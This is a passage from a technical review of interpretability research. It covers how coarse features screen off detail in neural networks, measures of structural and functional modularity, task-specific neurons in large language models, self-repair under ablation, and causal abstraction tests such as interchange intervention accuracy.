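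### Parts of the world and parts of a network

In the theorem, X₁ and X₂ are parts of the world, such as two patches of a photograph, whereas a leak involves parts of the neural network itself. A variable can screen off parts of the world from each other but fail to do so for parts of the network, or the reverse. For example, grammatical number might screen off nouns from verb forms in English while a particular model's choice of verb still depends on stray activity left by the word "cabinet". A network could also contain a feature that screens off its other activations very well but, like the "fish in a hand" feature, matches no natural division of the world.

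Applying the definition directly to a network can also give a trivial answer. Let X₁ be all the activations at layer 10, and let X₂ be the network's list of probabilities for the next word. X₁ determines X₂, so a latent can make them independent only if it also determines X₂. The redundancy condition requires X₂ to determine the latent. The only exact natural latent is therefore the output, or a relabeling of it, which doesn't explain how the network produced that output. A more useful test would compare parts that don't determine each other, such as the activations for two different words in a sentence.

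### Levels that predict their own future

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, start from systems that change over time, and ask when a coarse description is enough to predict its own future. Let Xₜ be the full state of a system at time t, and let Zₜ = f(Xₜ) be a coarse summary of it. The summary has *informational closure* if

I(past of X; future of Z | past of Z) = 0.

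This is the leak measure with the summary's future as the outcome and the system's detailed history as the fine detail. They use software as the model for such a level. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, not on which electrons are in the transistors.

Rosas and colleagues define two other kinds of closure by grouping histories. They put detailed histories of X in the same group if they give the same predictions for the future of Z. They then group the histories of Z in the same way, using only what is visible at the coarse level. If the two sets of groups match, the description has *causal closure*, and someone can control Z without looking at the finer level. They prove that this is equivalent to informational closure, and add that causal closure supports claims about the effects of interventions only if X includes everything relevant.

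*Computational closure* compares Z's groups with a third set of groups, which sorts the histories of X by what they predict about X itself. It holds if merging groups from this third set can produce Z's groups. As the review *Emergence* (2025) also notes, this condition is weaker than the other two, and a level can satisfy it and still leak. For example, suppose a machine prints a fair coin toss every second but makes each toss one second in advance. Someone who sees only the printout can't predict the next result, so all histories of the printout belong to a single group, and computational closure holds trivially. Someone who looks inside the machine can predict the next result perfectly, which is a leak of one bit. Informational closure is therefore the better test of whether detail matters.

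Rosas and colleagues give an example that passes this test, a simple model of gas in two connected chambers. At each step, the model picks one molecule at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. If q = 1 and 30 of 40 molecules are in the left chamber, the count there falls to 29 with probability 75% or rises to 31 with probability 25%, regardless of which 30 molecules they are. The count screens off the molecules' identities from all future counts, because the model is a lumpable Markov chain. But it gives almost no information about where molecule 7 will be at the next step.

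A closed description can also be useless. A stream of pure noise unconnected to the rest of the system is informationally closed, because the rest of the system doesn't help to predict it. Rosas and colleagues rule out such cases by checking whether the description involves any computation, meaning whether different histories lead to different predictions.

In a transformer, layers could stand in for time steps. A set of features would be closed if the features at layer 19 predicted those at layer 20 as well as the full layer 19 activations did, and so on up to the output. This is a much stricter test than whether one feature predicts one verb. A researcher who found such a set could write down the network's algorithm and run it without the network.

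### Temperature and parity

Temperature is the standard example of a coarse feature that makes fine detail irrelevant. Wentworth and Lorell consider a gas at equilibrium in a container, divided into chunks that are small but contain many molecules. Each chunk gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, so redundancy holds approximately. Because collisions between molecules quickly amplify tiny differences, an observer who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about one chunk from the exact state of a distant one. Mediation therefore also holds approximately.

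Temperature is redundant across chunks of a gas only if each chunk contains many atoms. In a monatomic gas, the energy of N atoms typically gives the temperature to within a fraction √(2/(3N)) of its value, which is about 0.08% for a million atoms but about 80% for a single atom.

Parity is the opposite case. A string of bits has odd parity if it contains an odd number of 1s, and even parity otherwise. Take 40 fair, independent bits, let Y be their parity, and let C be a description that includes 39 of them. C keeps 97.5% of the detail, but the missing bit determines the answer, so the leak is one bit, the largest possible for a yes-or-no outcome. Correlating each bit with the parity wouldn't show which bits matter, because each bit alone is uncorrelated with it. Parity also isn't a natural latent of the 40 bits, because no single bit reveals it and, given the parity, any 39 bits determine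 the last.

Cryptographic hash functions behave similarly. They turn a file into a short string of bits, and changing one letter of the file typically changes about half of those bits. Knowing the file's topic, length and style doesn't help predict its hash.

But parity can be an excellent coarse variable for a different outcome. Rosas and colleagues discuss a row of cells arranged in a circle, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell's new value is the parity of the sum of its old value and its two neighbours' old values. Each old value is counted in three new ones, and tripling a number doesn't change whether it is odd, so the parity of the whole row never changes. The row's current parity therefore predicts its future parity perfectly, whatever the individual cells do.

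Language includes both kinds of problem. The tone of a film review is a bit like temperature, since most paragraphs reveal it and a reader can safely skip one. Whether the brackets in a line of code balance is more like parity, because one missing bracket changes the answer. A network that handles both tasks can't discard the same kinds of detail in each, so there is little reason to expect its features to screen off the same amount of detail in both.

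### Objections to natural latents

The definition takes the division of the world into X₁ and X₂ as given, and whether a variable counts as a natural latent can depend on that division. For example, two particles might be either both near +1 or both near −1, each with independent random scatter. Either particle's position is enough to tell which case it is, so the shared sign is close to a natural latent. But the same system can also be described by the particles' average position and the distance between them. With suitable scatter these two quantities are independent, so the sign is no longer redundant.

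Defenders of natural latents can reply that physics favours some divisions over others. Things mostly affect what is near them, so it would be odd to define a variable that mixes five distant patches of space. This is a reasonable answer for gases and photographs, although the average position of two particles is an ordinary variable even when they are far apart. It helps less with a network's activations, where nearness means little and researchers still disagree about whether to use neurons or other directions. Tokens and layers provide ready-made divisions, but a researcher who wants to split the activations within one layer still has to choose how.

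Another objection is that many ordinary concepts don't meet the redundancy condition. A single atom of a dog doesn't reveal that it belongs to a dog. Larger chunks help, and Wentworth and Lorell also recommend them because their error bound gets worse as the number of observables grows. For example, they suggest treating 1,000 rolls of a biased die as two batches of 500. But some properties, such as parity, depend on how all the parts fit together, and no choice of chunks will make them redundant.

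Critics have also argued that the theorems assume a compact summary exists, when the hardest part is explaining why the world should have so many of them and how to find them. And loosening the conditions enough to cover everyday things like windows may allow a vast number of natural abstractions, with a network's architecture and training determining which of them it uses. The 2025 theorem doesn't address either point. It does address an older complaint, that the programme's results applied only to infinitely many variables, since it works for two variables and states its errors explicitly.

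Finally, information theory doesn't account for how much computation it takes to use information. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but is useless to anyone without the key. Similarly, the theorem guarantees that some function turns Bob's latent into Alice's, but not that anyone could compute it. A network's later layers can only use information in a form they can process, so for interpretability the form matters as much as the amount.

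### Tests on trained networks

Direct tests of natural latents on neural networks have so far been little more than rough checks on small image models. Rosas and colleagues apply their framework to a Hopfield network, a simple neural network model of memory whose weights come from a formula rather than training.

In an experiment closer to ordinary practice, *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) trained small image networks on pictures of coloured shapes. The task involved two properties, shape and colour, each with two possible values, while the object's size and orientation and the colours of the floor and walls varied at random. In a network with eight layers, the deeper layers scored higher on a measure of how abstractly they represented shape and colour. Networks initialised with smaller random weights also had more abstract final layers after training.

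This fits the idea that irrelevant detail matters less as a network processes its input, but an abstraction score doesn't measure how much detail leaks. A layer could represent "cube" the same way against every wall colour and still pass the wall colour on to later layers, where it might affect the answer.

A leak is hard to measure directly because the fine detail in a real network consists of thousands of numbers. Almost every combination of them occurs only once in any dataset, so a researcher can't estimate P(Y | C, D) by counting. But a language model already computes next-token probabilities from its activations, and the researcher can use these to find an upper bound on the leak. Let C be the feature values that a sparse autoencoder finds at one layer, for every token in the text, and let Y be a next token sampled from the model. The researcher runs the model once with its original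 activations and once with the autoencoder's reconstructions, then calculates the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. Averaged over many inputs, this divergence is at least as large as the leak, because the second run uses only C, and the leak is the smallest average divergence that any prediction from C alone can achieve.

A small divergence is therefore good evidence of a small leak, at least on the inputs tested. A large divergence could mean that the features have lost information that matters, or that the reconstructions keep this information but the later layers process them badly because they are unlike the activations those layers were trained on. Either explanation could account for Gao and colleagues' result for GPT-4.

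## Measuring modularity in trained networks

Understanding a network one module at a time requires the rest of the network to depend on each module through only a few coarse signals. Researchers have mostly measured two simpler properties. Structural modularity is high when the weights divide neurons into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Functional modularity is high when different sets of neurons do different jobs, such as grammar and arithmetic. A network can have one without the other. Two groups of neurons with few connections between them might each do half of every job, while two sets of neurons with separate jobs might exchange signals all the time.

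### Cutting a network into groups

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured structural modularity by treating a network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and each connection is an edge whose strength is the absolute value of the weight, so signs and biases play no part. A neuron's degree is the total strength of its edges. The volume of a group X, written vol(X), is the sum of its neurons' degrees, and W(X, X̄) is the total strength of the edges that lead out of the group. If we divide the network into k groups, the normalized cut, or n-cut, is

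n-cut(X₁, …, X_k) = W(X₁, X̄₁)/vol(X₁) + … + W(X_k, X̄_k)/vol(X_k).

The n-cut adds up, over all k groups, the share of each group's connection strength that leads out of the group. Dividing it by k gives the average share, and a low average means the groups are well separated.

For example, suppose input neurons a and c feed hidden neurons b and d. The connections a–b and c–d have strength 3, and a–d and c–b have strength 1, so every neuron has degree 4. The groups {a, b} and {c, d} each have volume 8, and the connections between them have a total strength of 2. The n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5, which means that 25% of each group's volume comes from connections to the other group. Grouping a with d and b with c instead raises the n-cut to 1.5 and that share to 75%.

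A real network has far too many possible groupings to try them all. Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which finds a good grouping though not always the best one:

1. Put the edge strengths in a matrix A and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D, and compute the normalized Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A).
2. Find the k eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron, and when the eigenvalue is small, strongly connected neurons get similar numbers.
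3. Treat each neuron's k numbers as the coordinates of a point.
4. Sort the points into k groups of near neighbours with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

In the four-neuron example with k = 2, one eigenvector gives every neuron the same number. The other gives +1 to a and b and −1 to c and d, so the algorithm picks the better grouping.

Any uneven set of weights will form clusters of some sort, even by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore randomly shuffled the entries of each layer's weight matrix, which keeps the same numbers but destroys their arrangement, and clustered the shuffled network in the same way, usually repeating this 50 times per network. If a trained network has a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffles, its clusters come from how training arranged the weights.

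### Trained networks are slightly clustered

The first results were mixed. An earlier version of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), trained small fully connected networks on three sets of images and removed 90% of their weights. It then divided each network into four groups and compared its n-cut with those of 320 shuffles. All ten networks trained on pictures of clothing had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffles, and so did seven of the ten trained on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, one of the ten did, and five had a higher n-cut than all of their shuffles. When training included dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, nine of the ten CIFAR-10 networks had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffles.

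A network can pass this test without being modular in the everyday sense. The 2020 paper described the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". In the clothing networks trained without dropout, about 47% of a typical group's connection strength led out of the group, compared with about 50% after shuffling.

The 2021 paper covered more kinds of network and used twelve groups. Dividing its n-cuts by twelve gives the average share of connection strength that leads out of a group:

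| Network | Trained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits, pruned | 74% | 77% |
| Same, with dropout | 70% | 77% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, pruned | 68% | 30% |
| Same, with dropout | 53% | 66% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 65% | 68% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.4% | 34.9% |

VGG and ResNet are families of convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs. Filan and colleagues found that all six ImageNet networks they examined had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffles. ResNet-50's n-cut was lower by only half a percentage point, but this stood out because its shuffles had nearly identical n-cuts. In every trained network in the table, at least a third of the average group's connection strength goes to other groups, whereas the parts of Simon's nearly decomposable systems are only weakly linked.

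More strangely, shuffling made the pruned VGG without dropout look far more clustered. But a low n-cut doesn't always indicate a sensible division. When Filan and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on squared weights, some had an n-cut near zero because a few neurons had become disconnected from the rest, so the researchers trained replacements for those networks.

Clusters seem to come from learning something, not merely from running the training procedure. Networks trained on random images with random labels that they couldn't learn were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions. In all ten cases, networks that memorized a smaller random set were more clusterable than any of their shuffled versions.

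The evidence that the clusters reflect separate jobs is less clear. In one experiment, each image held two digits side by side, and the network had to add them and report the last digit of the sum. This task suits a network that processes each half separately, and the trained networks were more clusterable, relative to their shuffled versions, than networks trained on images with the same digit twice. In another experiment, some images showed digits and others showed vertical lines to count. If networks used a separate region for each kind of image, a network trained on the mixture should have had a lower n-cut than a network trained on either kind alone, but its n-cut fell between the two.

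### Few connections don't guarantee separate jobs

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether clusters of neurons have specific functions. They split each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. A piece is *important* if removing it harms the network's performance, and *coherent* if its neurons respond to a common feature of the input. The pieces were important more often than chance would predict, but they weren't always more important than random groups on average. They were reliably more coherent, though not with respect to the classes the networks had to recognize. The clusters therefore have some relation to what the neurons do, but researchers need statistics to detect it.

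A sharper test is to build a network with a known degree of structural modularity and check whether its modules do separate jobs. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, connected two modules of 100 neurons each and gave each module its own handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module can do nearly all of the task alone. It only needs to send the other module one bit, indicating whether its digit is odd or even.

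If the network has a fraction p of the possible connections between the modules, a standard measure of structural modularity is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

Q is 0 when every neuron is connected to every other, and 0.5 when there are no connections between the modules. Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways. They retrained a narrow output layer to see which digit a module could identify, and they searched for the 5% of weights that best recognized one digit and checked which module contained them. They also measured how similar a module's activity stayed when its own digit was fixed and the other digit changed. This last measure comes close to testing for screening off, since it checks whether anything besides a module's own digit affects its state.

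On two of the measures, specialization began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, which corresponds to fewer than 1% of the possible connections. In the search for weights, specialization rose earlier but stayed modest until Q was about 0.4. At Q = 0.35, which most researchers would call highly modular, the modules showed little or no specialization. This is less surprising given that 1% of the possible connections is still 100 connections in each direction to carry a one-bit message, and nothing in training discouraged the networks from using more than they needed.

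*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), the final version of the work, used modules of 25 neurons and again found only weak specialization at Q above 0.4. Specialization was stronger when the two digits were independent, when neurons or connections were scarce, and when each module had its own input. If both modules received both digits, they specialized mainly when neither module was large enough to recognize two digits by itself. These are toy networks, and a large language model might behave differently, but the results show that researchers can't infer that modules do separate jobs from moderately clustered weights.

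### Which neurons a language model needs for which task

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) starts from the tasks that models perform. It studies six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning such as arithmetic, logic and code (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). The researchers chose these domains because neuroscientists have found a separate brain network for each, although many of the 46 tasks have never been tested on brains.

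Every question came in two versions, with a small change that altered the right answer. For example, "132 − 129 =" became "130 − 129 =", and a rubber duck dropped into a bath became an iron chain dropped into a pool. To find the neurons that mattered, Han and colleagues used attribution patching, which gives neuron i the score

(zᵢ on the original − zᵢ on the alternative) × ∂L/∂zᵢ.

Here zᵢ is the neuron's activation, and L measures how strongly the model favours the original version's answer over the alternative's. The first factor is large if the neuron responds to the change in the question. The gradient ∂L/∂zᵢ is large if a small change in the neuron's activation would have a large effect on L. The product estimates how much L would change if the neuron's activation were replaced with its value from the other version. This estimate treats the network as linear, which makes it possible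 to score over a million neurons at once.

Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons selected for both divided by the number selected for either. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap, without access to the domain labels, recovered the four domains fairly well. It did much worse when it grouped them by similarity of wording.

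Two tasks with an overlap of 12.9% share about 23% of their top neurons, and two with an overlap of 3.0% share about 6%. Two random lists of this length would share about 0.1%. Tasks in different domains therefore share far fewer top neurons than tasks in the same domain, but roughly 60 times as many as expected by chance. Some of this excess arises because the top neurons for every domain are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, though that probably doesn't explain most of it.

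The researchers then checked these lists by ablation. While the model performed one task, they set the top neurons for a different task to the values those neurons would have had on the alternative version of the question. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

| Domain | Own neurons, other tasks in the domain | Own neurons, tasks in other domains | Other domains' neurons, tasks in this domain |
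|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language is the most separate domain. For social reasoning, the differences weren't statistically significant, and ablating a social task's neurons did only about twice as much damage to other social tasks as ablating neurons from elsewhere. The overall average of 25.9 points is weighted heavily toward formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain task pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19 points.

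As a baseline, Han and colleagues applied the same method to GPT-2 small, a much older model with 124 million parameters. It answered both versions correctly on 77% of the language questions, but on only 3% to 9% of the questions in the other domains, where guessing would give 25%. It scored below chance there because it usually gave the same answer to both versions. Its neurons separated language from the other domains but hardly distinguished the three kinds of reasoning.

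This is good evidence that the wording of the tasks doesn't produce the pattern in every language model. Han and colleagues go further and conclude that the modular organization depends on a model's ability to solve the tasks. That may be right, but GPT-2 is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models, so the comparison can't separate the effects of ability and size. And when a model doesn't react to the change in a question, we can't learn much from its attribution scores about how it would answer that question.

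### What a small loss in other domains means

A loss of 2.5 points is small, and the domains probably don't rely heavily on the same neurons. But several features of the measurement make the loss a weak estimate of how much one domain affects another.

Accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes. If ablation lowers the probability of the right answer from 95% to 60%, the model's top answer is still right, so measured accuracy doesn't fall. But someone who used the original probabilities to predict how often the model gets the question right when sampled at random would be quite wrong. A measure in bits would record the change.

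The experiment also removed very few neurons. Han and colleagues repeated it in Qwen2.5-32B with longer lists of neurons, giving each domain equal weight. Removing the top 0.1% of neurons caused an average loss of 18.3 points within a domain and 2.0 points across domains. Removing the top 5% raised these losses to 43.0 and 16.6 points. The most important neurons for a task are therefore fairly specific to its domain, but a much larger population contributes to several domains, and describing the network as four separate modules would leave that population out.

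The results also depend on which values replace the neurons' activations. Suppose certain neurons keep track of the fact that the text is in English, and arithmetic would fail without them. Both versions of an arithmetic question are in English, so these neurons have nearly the same activation in both runs, and swapping one value for the other does almost nothing. The swap tests whether neurons carry the *difference* between two questions, and can miss neurons needed equally for both. Han and colleagues partly addressed this by setting the neurons to zero instead, again in Qwen2.5-32B. Losses in other domains stayed below one point. But losses within a domain also fell, from 32.9 to 6.2 points for formal reasoning, because a zero removes information while a swapped value pushes the model toward the wrong answer.

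Even perfectly selective damage wouldn't prove that the modules have a narrow interface, meaning that only a few coarse signals pass between them. Suppose a grammar module sends 500 numbers to an arithmetic module, which uses all of them to read word problems. Ablating the grammar module might not harm performance on "132 − 129 =", which contains hardly any grammar. The tasks would then look independent even though the interface is wide.

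Measuring the interface between the grammar and arithmetic modules would require tasks that use both, such as word problems. A researcher would hold fixed the message the grammar module is supposed to send, for example "Anna has three apples and eats one", and vary the rest of that module's activity. If the arithmetic changed, the arithmetic module would be receiving more than the message. Han and colleagues suggest future work on how a language system feeds a reasoning system.

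### Self-repair

Ablation can also understate how much a component matters, because later layers sometimes compensate for its absence, an effect called self-repair. Suppose attention head A adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and head B, in a later layer, adds nothing while A is active. If B adds 2 when A is ablated, the score falls by only 1. A researcher who looked only at the final score would estimate A's contribution as 1 instead of 3.

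McGrath and colleagues reported in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), found such compensation in several families of models when they ablated single attention heads. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts.

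Some self-repair needs no backup component, because transformers rescale the residual stream to a roughly constant size. If the stream is the sum of two vectors at right angles, with lengths 6 and 8, its length is 10. Removing the vector of length 6 reduces the total to 8, and rescaling then makes the remaining vector 25% larger than before the removal. If that vector also favours the right answer, its growth offsets part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda identified this rescaling as one cause of self-repair.

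Self-repair can bias measures of modularity in either direction. If language neurons help with arithmetic but other neurons compensate when they are ablated, the cross-domain loss will be too small, and the network will look more modular than it is. If the compensating neurons belong to the same domain as the ablated ones, the within-domain loss will be too small, and the network will look less modular than it is.

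The worst case is complete redundancy, where either of two groups of neurons can do a job alone. Ablating one group at a time then has no effect, and only ablating both shows that they matter. Testing every pair quickly takes a lot of compute, since 1,000 groups form 499,500 pairs. A faster check is to ablate A while holding the later layers at their original activations. In the example above, the score would then fall by 3 instead of 1, and the difference of 2 is the amount of repair.

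Self-repair also shows that ordinary inputs can hide a dependence between heads. Head B does nothing while A is working, so a researcher watching the network run normally would see no sign that B responds to A. The dependence appears only when something disturbs A, which an unusual input might also do.

### A test at the decision boundary

Another approach is to break a network into smaller networks and see whether they still make the same decisions. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) did this with classifiers in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*. They argue that overall accuracy is a poor test because most inputs are easy, and two networks can agree on all of those but have different decision boundaries. So they looked at inputs near the boundary, where a small change would alter the predicted class.

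The method makes a separate component for each class. For each component, it copies the whole network and learns which neurons to switch off, leaving the remaining weights unchanged. It learns this from ordinary examples and from inputs constructed to lie very close to the decision boundary. Each component then scores its own class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

A network passes if it meets three conditions. First, on the 20% of test inputs where the original network's top two scores are closest, the components may disagree with the original at most 10% of the time, with an allowance for sampling error. Second, no two components may overlap by more than 0.5, calculated as Han and colleagues do. Third, each component must be at least 30% smaller than the original.

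| Test of BERT-small, a small language transformer | Disagreement near the boundary | Largest overlap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 classes of encyclopedia text | 5.2% | 0.36 | Pass |
| Same, starting from the largest weights | 12.7% | 0.92 | Fail |
| Same, removing individual weights with an existing pruning method | 1.0% | 0.99 | Fail |
| 4 classes of news | 21.3% | 0.40 | Fail |

The pruning method in the third row shows why the overlap condition is necessary. It preserved the network's decisions almost perfectly, but only by keeping nearly the same weights for every class. Lee and colleagues also tested two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, the convolutional network ResNet-34 and the vision transformer DeiT-small. Both failed in every configuration because their components either overlapped almost completely or changed too many of the original decisions.

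Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers largely allow such a decomposition and that vision models often don't. The evidence for language transformers is thin, since it comes from one small model that passed once and failed on news. Even where that model passed, results differed widely between classes. One component disagreed with the original on 51% of its boundary inputs, though combining all 14 scores corrected most of the errors.

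The overlap condition is also easier to meet than it sounds. Each component in the passing case keeps half of the neurons that the method can remove. Two random halves would overlap by 0.33 on average, so the limit of 0.5 rules out near-copies but doesn't require separate modules. At the measured maximum of 0.36, two components share about 53% of their neurons.

A failure is also hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues attribute the results to how each network represents its classes "rather than the decomposition method itself", but the table gives reason to doubt this. With the same network and data, changing only where the search for components started turned a pass into a fail. A better search might therefore find components in ResNet-34 too. The result for news also depends on the threshold, since it would have passed with a limit of 25% disagreement.

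Finally, the components run separately, each on its own copy of the input. The test can show that a smaller set of neurons is enough to recognize one class, which helps anyone who wants to analyse a smaller network, but it doesn't measure how those neurons influence the others when the whole network runs.

### Training networks to be modular

If ordinary training gives only partly modular networks, researchers can train for modularity directly. Filan and colleagues tried penalizing the eigenvalues used in spectral clustering. They first fixed the scale of each neuron's weights, because rescaling a neuron can change the n-cut without changing what the network computes. On tiny images of digits, the penalty lowered the n-cut of pruned networks from 7.1 to 5.5 but also lowered their accuracy from 93.4% to 89.6%.

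Before training, a simpler method gives each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, strengthens the connections between neurons with the same tag, and weakens the others. After ordinary training and pruning on digits, the n-cut was 5.8, compared with 8.9 for networks without tags, and accuracy was the same. This suggests that gradient descent will keep a modular arrangement if it starts with one, even though it doesn't usually find one by itself. The method had much less effect on convolutional networks.

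Béna and Goodman's experiments showed that clustered weights don't guarantee separate functions. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) therefore made groups of neurons compete instead of clustering the weights. They divided a layer of 512 neurons into 4 to 16 modules. For each image, the network keeps only the module with the strongest activity and sets the others to zero.

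The risk is that one module wins every time. To prevent this, Rossigneux and Haroun turned the modules' activity on input x into a list of probabilities q(x), and trained the network to minimize

task error + α × (average of H(q(x)) − H(average of q(x))).

H is entropy, as in the measure of leaks. Making H(q(x)) small gives each image one clear winning module, and making the entropy of the average large spreads the wins across modules. Together, the penalty's two terms reward the network for making the choice of module informative about the image, without using the image's class.

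On 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Classes of the same general kind, such as dog breeds, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. In the same comparison, a penalty for clustered weights reduced accuracy without producing specialized modules.

In one control experiment that bears on the results from language models, Rossigneux and Haroun trained a network with the same penalty but left every module on during training. Its modules also specialized, but they worked poorly when the researchers later ran them one at a time, because they had come to rely on each other. So modules can have clearly different jobs and still need a lot of information from one another. Selective ablation would reveal the different jobs but not how much the modules depend on each other.

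Switching off all but one module removes crosstalk within that layer, but it may create a new kind of leak. When two modules are almost equally active, a tiny difference in the input can change which one runs, so later layers receive a completely different set of activations.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI restricted individual connections instead of groups of neurons. They trained language models with nearly all weights at zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything a model didn't need for a simple task, such as closing a quotation mark in computer code. The remaining part was roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well, and it often consisted of neurons with clear meanings and a few connections that a person could follow.

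For a model of a given size, forcing more weights to zero made it easier to understand but worse at predicting text. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas the smallest model that Han and colleagues studied has 24 billion.

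## Causal abstraction: testing a coarse model by intervention

Ablating a group of neurons can show that a network depends on them, but not what they compute. To test a claim about what they compute, researchers can write it as a small program, make matching changes inside the program and the network, and compare the results. The theory of causal abstraction defines when such a program is a correct simplification of the network.

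### Two models and a map between them

The theory treats both the program and the network as structural causal models. A structural causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a function that computes each variable from its direct causes, sometimes with random noise. In a neural network, the variables are the inputs, activations and outputs. Intervening on a variable X, written do(X = x), means replacing its function with a fixed value x and recomputing everything downstream.

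An abstraction map, τ, connects the detailed model M to the coarse model E. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) builds the map in two steps. It first assigns each detailed variable either to one coarse variable or to a set of unmapped variables, which the explanation treats as irrelevant. It then gives a rule for computing each coarse variable's value from the detailed variables assigned to it. For example, the rule might label the subject "plural" whenever the activation along a certain direction is above zero.

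The coarse model is correct if it meets the consistency condition. For every intervention μ on the detailed model and the matching intervention ν on the coarse one,

τ(M after do(μ)) = E after do(ν).

A coarse model is a causal abstraction of a network if intervening on the network and then summarising the result gives the same answer as summarising first and then intervening on the coarse model. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to Simon and Ando's work on replacing many variables with a few.

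In this framework, a leak is a pair of detailed states that have the same coarse value but lead to different outcomes. The coarse model makes the same prediction for both, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. Unlike the measure in bits, this definition works even when two variables always go together in the data. A coarse model can also fail without a leak because its formula is wrong.

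Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and x₁ + x₂, and its output is half the sum of these three values. The coarse model has a single hidden variable, whether x₁ ≥ x₂, which determines which number it outputs. Without interventions, the two models give the same output for every input.

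The coarse model and the network can disagree after an intervention. Suppose the inputs are 3 and 4, and a researcher replaces the first two hidden values with those from a run on 9 and 2. The coarse variable now indicates that the first number is larger, so the coarse model outputs 3, while the network outputs (7 + 0 + 7)/2 = 7. If the values come from a run on 5 and 4 instead, the coarse variable is the same but the network outputs 4. The size of the difference between the two numbers in the copied run therefore leaks into the network's output, although Geiger and colleagues present the simplification as exact.

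### Interchange intervention accuracy

Researchers usually test a coarse model by making the same interchange intervention in it and in the neural network. They copy the value of the variable under test from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base. Then they check whether the coarse model and the network give the same output.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of trials in which the outputs match. If the source is always the same as the base, the swap changes nothing, so IIA is the share of inputs on which the two models agree.

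Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a task on two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural program checks each pair separately and then compares the two results. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, which gives 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources, one for each pair's result. A network they built by hand passes all of these tests.

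Inspecting the weights of a network *trained* on this task doesn't reveal whether it uses the program. In an earlier study, Geiger and others found no set of neurons that matched the program's variables, but they did find a match after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until swapping values along the chosen directions changes the output as the program predicts.

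### A network that adds three numbers

IIA can be perfect even when there is a leak. Suppose a network adds three whole numbers, a, b and c. It stores S = a + b, but a also affects the output through a second, weaker path, so the network outputs round(S + c + 0.1a). The coarse model leaves out the second path and outputs S + c.

If a, b and c each range from 0 to 4, there are 125 inputs and 15,625 pairs of base and source inputs. The extra term never exceeds 0.4, and rounding always removes it, so swapping S between runs gives an IIA of 100%.

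| Test | Network's total | Network's output | Coarse model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c = 4, 1, 2, with S = 7 from another run | 7 + 2 + 0.4 = 9.4 | 9 | 9 |
| a, b, c = 6, 1, 2, with S = 7 from another run | 7 + 2 + 0.6 = 9.6 | 10 | 9 |
| a, b, c = 4, 1, 2, with a changed to 6 on the second path only | 5 + 2 + 0.6 = 7.6 | 8 | 7 |

At a = 6, the network's output is off by one. If a ranged from 0 to 9 and halves rounded up, IIA would fall to 50%.

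The intervention in the last row of the table reveals the leak without an unusual input. The researcher leaves S alone and changes only what a sends along the omitted path. The coarse model predicts that this will have no effect. Unlike ablation, which tests whether the parts an explanation includes are needed, this intervention tests whether the parts it leaves out are irrelevant.

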